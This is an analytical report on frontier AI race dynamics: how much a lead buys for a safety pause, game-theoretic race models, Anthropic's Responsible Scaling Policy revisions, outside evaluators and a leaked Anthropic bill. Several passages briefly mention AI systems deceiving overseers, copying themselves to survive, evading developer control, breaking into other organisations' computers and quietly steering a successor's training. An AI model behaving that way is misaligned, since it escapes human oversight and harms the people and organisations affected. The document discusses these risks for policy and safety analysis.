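The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, makes a fuller case for using a lead to pause. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that a careful company must stop even if its rivals don't. Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If nobody can get one, his Plan C is for the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together. They would wait until the last possible moment to pause, so that AIs close to superintelligence could help with alignment research. They would then use up their joint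 lead over the nearest company that doesn't take alignment seriously, and release a superintelligence just before it caught up. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better plan in that case. He says that until about 2023, most of the AI safety community expected to need something like it.

CA23 objects that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use up. That is a serious problem if Anthropic pauses alone, but less of one for Alexander's plan, because Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google would no longer matter if they joined the pause.

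### What a lone pause can buy

Suppose a company stops, its nearest rival is L months behind and keeps going, and the necessary safety work takes T months. When the rival draws level, the company has finished this share of the work, up to a maximum of 1:

share = L / T

If a company with a 2-month lead pauses to do 12 months of safety work, it can finish one-sixth of that work before its rival catches up. It can then resume development with most of the work undone, or stay paused while the rival moves ahead. Either way, the pause delays the world's most capable AI by at most two months.

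AI could change both numbers. If it makes safety research k times faster and the rival's progress j times faster, the share becomes kL / jT. When k and j are equal, the share stays the same. The company in front has the stronger AI, so k might be larger than j, which is roughly what Alexander hopes for. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some support to this, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure.

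People disagree even more about how long alignment would take. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* recounts a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic about whether aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. The writer put the chance at 15 percent and Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5 percent, and they agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement. Lifland expects alignment to take many years and says the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

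### How large the leads are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little less than a month of progress.

The lead can change hands quickly among US companies. In Epoch's series, OpenAI's o1 led from December 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025. OpenAI retook the lead 16 days later with o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about two points above o1, well within the margin of error. For 2026, Amodei described a "several-month" lead, and CA23 predicted a lead of less than a month. These don't necessarily conflict, because Amodei was describing a lead that Anthropic had already partly given up, and CA23's figure was for how much would remain when Anthropic chose to stop.

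The gap between the United States and China is larger. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. In hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October, matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three of the institute's simulated networks.

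Other estimates of the gap disagree. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index describes it as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A small percentage gap can still represent several months of work. But the Stanford report also found that the two countries had repeatedly traded the lead, which contradicts Epoch's series, so the result evidently depends on the choice of tests.

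Gaps are also hard to measure in months. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models at irregular intervals, so comparing a trailing model with the next one above or below it gives a gap that is too long or too short. Smooth trend lines are better. The choice of method can change the result by months. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models this year at 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at the long-run rate, yet it measures the lag as four months. All these figures also describe only released models, and the companies have stronger ones that outsiders can't test.

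The formula above shows what such leads could buy. The last row uses MIRI's estimate of a couple of years.

| Who pauses | Lead over the nearest developer still racing | Share finished of one year's safety work | Share finished of ten years' safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US company | 1 month | 8% | 1% |
| All the leading US companies | 7 months | 58% | 6% |
| The United States and China | 24 months | All of it | 20% |

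These figures assume that AI speeds up safety research and rivals' progress equally. If it sped up safety research six times as much as their progress, a company with a month's lead could finish half of a year's safety work. An agreement with its American rivals would still give the company seven times as much time as its own lead, but the antitrust problem would remain.

### Racing to the Precipice

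A lead makes the world safer only if the leader chooses to spend it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out when a self-interested leader would do so. Their model is simple:

1. There are n teams. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first and wins, so precautions slow a team down.
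4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so it could expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which gives the highest safety level the leader can afford:

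s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, which is a formal version of the claim about second place. But halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.8, just as doubling the lead would.

The formula is also the same whichever team is ahead. If a company in second place starts to catch up, it shrinks the leader's margin and makes the leader less careful. If it then moves narrowly in front, its own margin is small too, so it is also less careful. In this model, a challenger makes the race safer only by getting further ahead than the old leader was.

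Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the outcome less safe in every column of the table. The full model has an exception when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

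Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut corners. When all teams have full information, a close race leads directly to a low safety level.

#### What fits 2026

The AI industry fits the description of a crowded field. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong ones in China. Precautions can also take time, as they did with Mythos. Public indexes and the loss figures released by OpenAI and Anthropic bring the companies closer to the case in which each knows the others' capabilities.

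Other assumptions in the model also fit the current situation badly. The model has a single winner, but followers now reach the leader's level within months. That assumption would become more realistic if recursive self-improvement gave the first company to achieve it an advantage that nobody could overcome. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in 2026 a trailing company's agents could do great harm too. All the teams also have the same values, which leaves out the main reason to prefer one company to another. If Anthropic cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than its rivals do, the model understates the benefit of having it in front.

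Perhaps most importantly, the teams choose their safety levels only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to full racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where full racing is 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If λ summarises the risk from racing, there are three possible results:

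| Risk from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | They may both race or both slow to the speed of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − g)α | They can settle into pacing, but endless racing by both is not an equilibrium |

In one of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, λ is 0.9, which falls between the dividing lines of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would do better by pacing. But if the rival always races, a leader that slows down earns 0.3396 instead of 0.3448 on the paper's scale. This loss of only about 1.5 percent is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race. If the rival will slow down once it has caught up, giving up the lead is worthwhile.

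Sometimes the leader does best by racing a little further before it pauses, similar to the plan CA23 attributes to Anthropic. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting costs too much. A company that races to the limit of what it can control could therefore weaken its own incentive to stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

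Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that breaks the pattern can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, knowing that a rival is close can only make a team hurry, since teams can't respond to each other's moves later. Companies today constantly watch one another and adjust, so the older result is a poor reason for them to keep their progress secret.

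### What chasing a lead does to rivals

People in a laboratory race behave a little as the theory of the safe leader predicts. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

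The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players tended to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned these tests, and the effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so that result needs repeating.

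If the effect is real, it supports the case for a careful leader less than it seems to, because every leader has rivals behind it. Winners also chose the unsafe move more often than losers did. Being ahead may make a company more cautious, but it may have had to take risks to get there, and its rivals may have copied those risks.

In a letter, Shaya Zarkesh makes much the same complaint about Anthropic's effect on OpenAI and Google. The distrust of rivals that Zarkesh describes corresponds to enmity in the 2013 model. If a company doubles both its lead and the enmity between the teams, the ratio of lead to enmity (Δ / e) stays the same, and the winner is no more careful than before.

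The argument about incentives seems right, but distrust hasn't stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from discussing pacing while they compete for the lead. They haven't yet agreed on a limit that would make either of them lose it.

### The argument about China

Many people who would like American companies to slow down think the United States must still stay ahead of China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that no court or election can remove might use very capable AI to watch its own people and dominate other countries. That could permanently destroy humanity's prospects even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. American law can't slow Chinese developers down, so Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

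Bengio rejects this argument, along with each American company's claim that it must come first because only it will use the technology morally. He says that neither the two countries nor the companies are prepared to build AI safely. If the winner can't control what it has built, its nationality makes little difference. He recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, a plan "undone by a race that neither side would step out of first".

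The offer failed and both countries then built enormous arsenals, which supports his warning more than his optimism. Bengio also cares who leads, and he hopes a coalition of middle powers can overtake today's companies with a safer design. He objects to winning with methods that nobody knows how to control. Someone who thinks those methods will probably work has much more reason to worry about who wins.

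Even for that person, the argument only justifies keeping American companies as a group ahead of China. It gives Anthropic no reason to beat OpenAI. If the American lead is about seven months, the companies could together give up several months of it before a Chinese company passed them, but not the years that Lifland wants. Racing also widens the lead less than it appears to, because of distillation and theft.

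### What would settle it

If OpenAI and Google respond to Anthropic's delay and its 14-day waiting period by adopting similar limits over the next few months, a leader can slow down and expect its rivals to do the same, and a pause achieves more than the simple formula predicts. If they use the time to overtake Anthropic, its critics and its investors will both have reason to doubt that it can repeat the experiment without falling too far behind.

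The size of the leads is easier to establish. Evaluators embedded at several companies could run the same tests on unreleased models and publish how many months apart the companies are. They could also measure how much AI speeds up alignment research compared with capability research, which is the ratio of k to j in the formula.

Anthropic could settle part of the argument about its intentions by announcing the capability level at which it would stop, how long it would wait, what research it would do, and what results would allow it to continue. Outsiders could then check whether it kept to the plan when a rival was a month behind.

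The hardest thing to learn is whether China would slow down in return. Chinese leaders might match an American slowdown that they could verify, or they might use it to catch up. An American slowdown of a few weeks, with inspectors from both sides, would start to show which, and would use up only a small part of a seven-month lead.

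## Whether companies keep their own safety promises

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to hold back stronger models until it had safeguards to match them. In February 2026, it withdrew the part of the promise that applied regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed themselves similar flexibility.

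### How an if-then policy works

The RSP was a set of conditional promises: if a model can do X, Anthropic must first have safeguard Y. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of 2023 needed only ASL-2. For the next level, the policy went roughly like this:

1. At set intervals, staff test whether a model could significantly help someone to make a biological or chemical weapon.
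2. If it could, the company needs ASL-3 safeguards. These include measures against misuse, such as filters on dangerous questions and answers, and enough security to stop ordinary criminals from stealing the model's weights.
3. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company waits. It may not release the model, and it may have to stop training stronger ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. Anthropic hoped to fill in those levels, which mattered most for existential risk, once it knew more. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the policy an "IOU on the most important questions".

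### The argument of autumn 2023

Evan Hubinger, who had helped to draft the policy, defended it that October in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). The Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in March, and Hubinger complained that the campaigners had no coherent policy. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, so he told them to get that condition written into the companies' policies.

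Hubinger's plan depended on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and he thought researchers could already measure this reliably with enough work. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would try, which nobody knew how to measure well. Companies could therefore keep scaling while their models were too weak to take over. After that, they would have to stop until they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, which would force them to move resources from scaling to interpretability.

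Governments would then make the policies compulsory. Hubinger argued that governments are good at dealing with the last 20 percent of an industry once the other 80 percent has accepted a standard. He also thought companies would sign up fairly easily, because people are more willing to give up future value than value they already have.

Simeon Campos, a specialist in AI risk management, attacked the whole approach later that month in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). Campos pointed out that other dangerous industries begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable. American regulators expect the designer of a nuclear reactor to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic gave no such figure. It called accidents caused by misaligned AI "speculative" and "unlikely" without saying how unlikely, so a model could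 pass every test without anyone knowing whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

Campos also objected to what he called a "white knight clause". Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency in which a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Campos thought this exception voided the commitments. He wanted companies to rename their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", admit that they could not show these were sufficient, and say what regulation would be. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made a milder version of Campos's first complaint. It compared the policy with British government guidance and called for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

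Campos anticipated the objection that nobody could honestly have put a number on these risks in 2023. He wrote that in risk management, being unable to show that a risk is acceptable counts as a failure, and that engineers can claim a reactor's risks are acceptable only because they understand reactors.

The two sides were closer on regulation than the titles of their essays suggest. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also supportive, said good policies could greatly reduce the risk but were no substitute for law. In early 2025 a commenter on Hubinger's essay wrote that voluntary policies seemed unlikely to make companies pause alone, though policies enforced by regulation might. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

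That step came late and only in part, and the interpretability step has gone worse. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus away from explaining models fully, and the company continues to train stronger models. People can dispute whether today's models are capable enough to have triggered Hubinger's condition, but no company has adopted it, so triggering it would have no effect.

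### What version 3 changed

Anthropic had loosened the policy before, and gave reasons for doing so. In October 2024 it let six months of improvements build up between full rounds of testing, up from three. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own, and required only further tests and faster preparation instead. In May 2025, about a week before first applying ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

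Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever anyone else did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one list of safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

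#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that one company's restraint does little to reduce the total risk. If five developers each impose an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. If one stops, it falls only to about 7.8 percent. Anthropic thinks stopping could even increase the risk, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

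The reasoning is dangerous because it is sound for each company taken alone, so all five could use it, and then none would stop.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- **The tests did not give clear answers.** Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.
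- **Governments did not respond as it had hoped.** The company had expected that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would help persuade others to act. Its own uncertainty made for a weak case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Some safeguards may be impossible for one company.** The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says that it is "currently not possible".

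Anthropic could have defined the blank levels to be easy to comply with. It says it rejected this option because that would have defeated the policy's purpose.

#### What it still promises

The new policy contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

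| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match their safety, and to delay if it must |
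| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table omits the situation most people in this debate expect, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises to explain its decision publicly, but it doesn't promise to wait. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, which would put the company near the threshold if AI is responsible for most of the gain.

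Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it grades itself on them. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the company goes ahead mainly because rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

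#### Whether it broke its word

Anthropic abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats this change as a matter of trust. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, was not there when it made the original promises.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic employee, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee concedes that readers could easily have taken the promises as more binding. Hubinger's essay, for example, described companies making "commitments to stop scaling".

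The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, was more forgiving. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Honesty is better, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it had put the company at that disadvantage. If a company can rewrite its own rule when the rule looks likely to become a heavy burden, outsiders should expect it to keep the rule only while the burden is manageable.

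#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Critics concentrate on Anthropic because it promised the most, but both of its main rivals had allowed for competition earlier.

| Company | What the first version required | What it later added about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: hold back models until safeguards are ready | February 2026: no unilateral commitment to the stricter safeguards |
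| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models whose remaining risk is "medium" or lower, and stop developing any that remain "critical" | April 2025: OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold if safeguards are not ready, or take other precautions | February 2025: its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

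OpenAI's framework faced a serious test in September 2026, when the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. The framework probably made the model safer to sell. But OpenAI itself decided that its new protections were good enough, and many critics want someone else to make that decision.

### Checks from outside

Joe Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier developer to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR because of this problem. Benton's former colleagues at Anthropic are "terrified" of the systems they are building, so better intentions alone would not fix the problem.

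The argument for outside checks is partly political. Benton would count it as a win if AI progress stayed at today's pace, but doubts that the public will demand restraint while it can't see what is happening. A company could lose control of its systems, or go through an intelligence explosion, without anyone outside knowing. Benton therefore wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to recursive self-improvement, and to report near-misses as well as accidents. Benton also wants companies' safety frameworks to be required to meet a minimum standard, with independent assessors checking that the companies follow them.

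Within three weeks there was a good example of what Benton meant. The public learned from a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models first broke into other organisations' computers.

#### What evaluators can see

Version 3 of the RSP requires Anthropic to send its Risk Report to at least one external reviewer if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer gets a nearly complete copy, has 30 days to comment, and may publish criticisms as long as they reveal no confidential information. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

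Review is useful, but a reviewer mostly reads what the company has chosen to write. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei promised to admit in September, come from independent organisations such as METR. With nearly the same access as an employee, they could look for what the company left out and check, for example, whether it was keeping to a waiting period.

METR's work so far shows what outside reviewers can add. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's about the agents' motives. It also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. According to Mowshowitz's summary in October, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. A company assessing itself has little reason to publish such criticism of its own method.

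But METR's access to OpenAI was short and limited. An evaluator who depends on an invitation may not get another one after a harsh report. The field is also small, and many of the people qualified to inspect these systems learned their skills at the companies. Benton will be checking an industry that includes former colleagues and a former manager, Hubinger. Anthropic's rules exclude relatives and partners of its staff from serving as reviewers, but not former colleagues.

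An evaluator can object to a company's decision but can't block it. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

#### The White House Accord

The US government responded by asking the companies to check themselves more carefully. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

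Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text mentions future "laws or regulations", so it leaves Congress free to go further.

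It is valuable mainly because competitors have publicly accepted the same principle, including some that had shown little interest in outside evaluation. But a company that ignored it would face embarrassment at most.

### The leaked bill

A law could give evaluators a right of entry and give someone the power to act on their findings. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic was showing to Congress. The draft surprised advocates of regulation because Anthropic had been calling for federal legislation since June.

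#### What the draft contained

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the draft's main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

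The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

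In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States could still have legislated on matters such as child safety.

Congress already had a rival bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft in June that would also override some state laws. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft was better on security, models escaping containment and automated AI research, but much weaker overall.

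#### Why people objected

- **Evaluators.** The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".
- **Blocking a model.** Nathan Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.
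- **Rigidity.** Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, argued that a law overriding the states should at least create rules that "can evolve in time".

For existential risk, the word "imminent" may be the worst problem. A misaligned model might quietly influence the training of its successor for months without doing visible damage, and by the time anyone could prove imminent danger in court, it could be too late.

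Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared a government that might enforce rules against it more than one that couldn't enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid. Hashim, a critic of the draft, describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz thinks the government has already shown, with Anthropic's Fable 5, that it can take a model down without proper procedure. That experience justifies a fair hearing for the developer, but the hearing could come after the model is offline. Mowshowitz wants that order because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

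#### What Anthropic answered

At first Anthropic stood by the draft. A spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that a weekend of criticism put the company on the defensive. Anthropic then agreed to make changes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

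Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded the most on state law. He said Anthropic would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. He also said the company had copied California's risk thresholds and that it was probably time to look at them again.

He defended the role of the courts by comparing it with emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplaces involve ordinary dangers, and that even there a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

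In November Amodei proposed a considerably stronger law. On 7 December he said he had not read the October text himself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he explained that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that his team went too far by writing a complete document and made the section on state law too broad. He said the company's position had not changed and that he would join the lobbying personally.

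His account is believable, and less sinister than a plan to weaken regulation. It also means that the company, which asks people to trust it to be careful, sent Congress a proposal on its most important subject without its chief executive reading it. Outsiders had a chance to object only because of the leak.

### Which promises last

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All three leading developers did, and several laws now require it |
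| Apply ASL-3 safeguards when a model needs them | Anthropic did so in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard |
| Specify safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic left them largely undefined, then replaced the levels with a requirement for strong safety arguments |
| Give 20 percent of computing power to the Superalignment team | OpenAI never did, according to unnamed sources |
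| Hold back models, whatever rivals do, until safeguards are adequate | Anthropic withdrew the promise |

Companies have mostly kept promises that were specific, fairly easy to carry out and due soon. Anthropic says it could apply the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and some other companies have since installed similar filters. But companies can be late in keeping even easy promises. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation.

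The promises that failed would have diverted a lot of computing power or time from the race. Hubinger had seen it as an advantage that companies would readily promise to give up future value. This turned out to be a weakness, because when the time came to give it up, Anthropic had much more to lose and closer rivals.

Companies sometimes accept real losses that no promise forced on them. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are good evidence that safety concerns can prevail inside a company when the loss is limited, but much weaker evidence that a company would accept a pause with no clear end.

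Making safety promises legally enforceable helps, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 allows fines for a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate compliance framework, the weaker one that Calvin complained about, and describes the RSP as voluntary. A law that enforces companies' own promises therefore also needs to set minimum standards.

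Safety promises are most likely to survive competition when they take it into account. Anthropic, for example, has promised to match its rivals if all of them have contained the risk. But this promise applies only when Anthropic has "strong evidence" of what its rivals are doing, and at present it can nearly always say that it doesn't. Evaluators working inside all the companies could supply that evidence, and Anthropic would then have to keep the promise or openly break it.

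## Whether safety researchers should work at these companies

Outside evaluators mostly check work that a company's own staff have already done. Staff have to run the first tests, protect the model weights and write the risk reports. Many of the people who could do this well are afraid of what the company is building, and if offered a job, they must decide whether to help an organisation that they think might contribute to human extinction. The specific job matters a great deal, because some jobs make models more capable, while others make existing models behave better or protect them from theft.

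### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, where he came to lead a team that studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he explains the decision and concedes most of what a critic of Anthropic would say.

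He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in time. He also doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk, and the only good reason he sees for trying to build it is that somebody else would do so anyway.

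Carlsmith joined because a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders find difficult, such as studying the strongest models and giving credible warnings about them. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals would, and thinks the good it does probably outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. Even if he is wrong about the company, he thinks one person's work there could still do good. He goes through the main objections:

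| Objection | Carlsmith's reply |
|---|---|
| Restraining AI development matters most, and outsiders are better placed to press for it | Restraint is extremely important, but many plans for it rely on safety research making progress in the meantime, and companies can support restraint too |
| Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent | This is a real concern, and he is adding to the problem |
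| Employees can't speak freely | Anthropic has to approve only what he writes about his work there, and he would see losing his public voice as a strong reason to leave |
| Colleagues will change his views | He published many of his views beforehand and will stay in touch with people who disagree |
| People will take his move as an endorsement | He wrote the essay partly to prevent that |

He also considers the argument that every company can excuse itself by pointing to the others, so each should act as it wants all of them to act. He replies that the argument works only among developers who reason alike, and that some intend to go ahead regardless of what others do.

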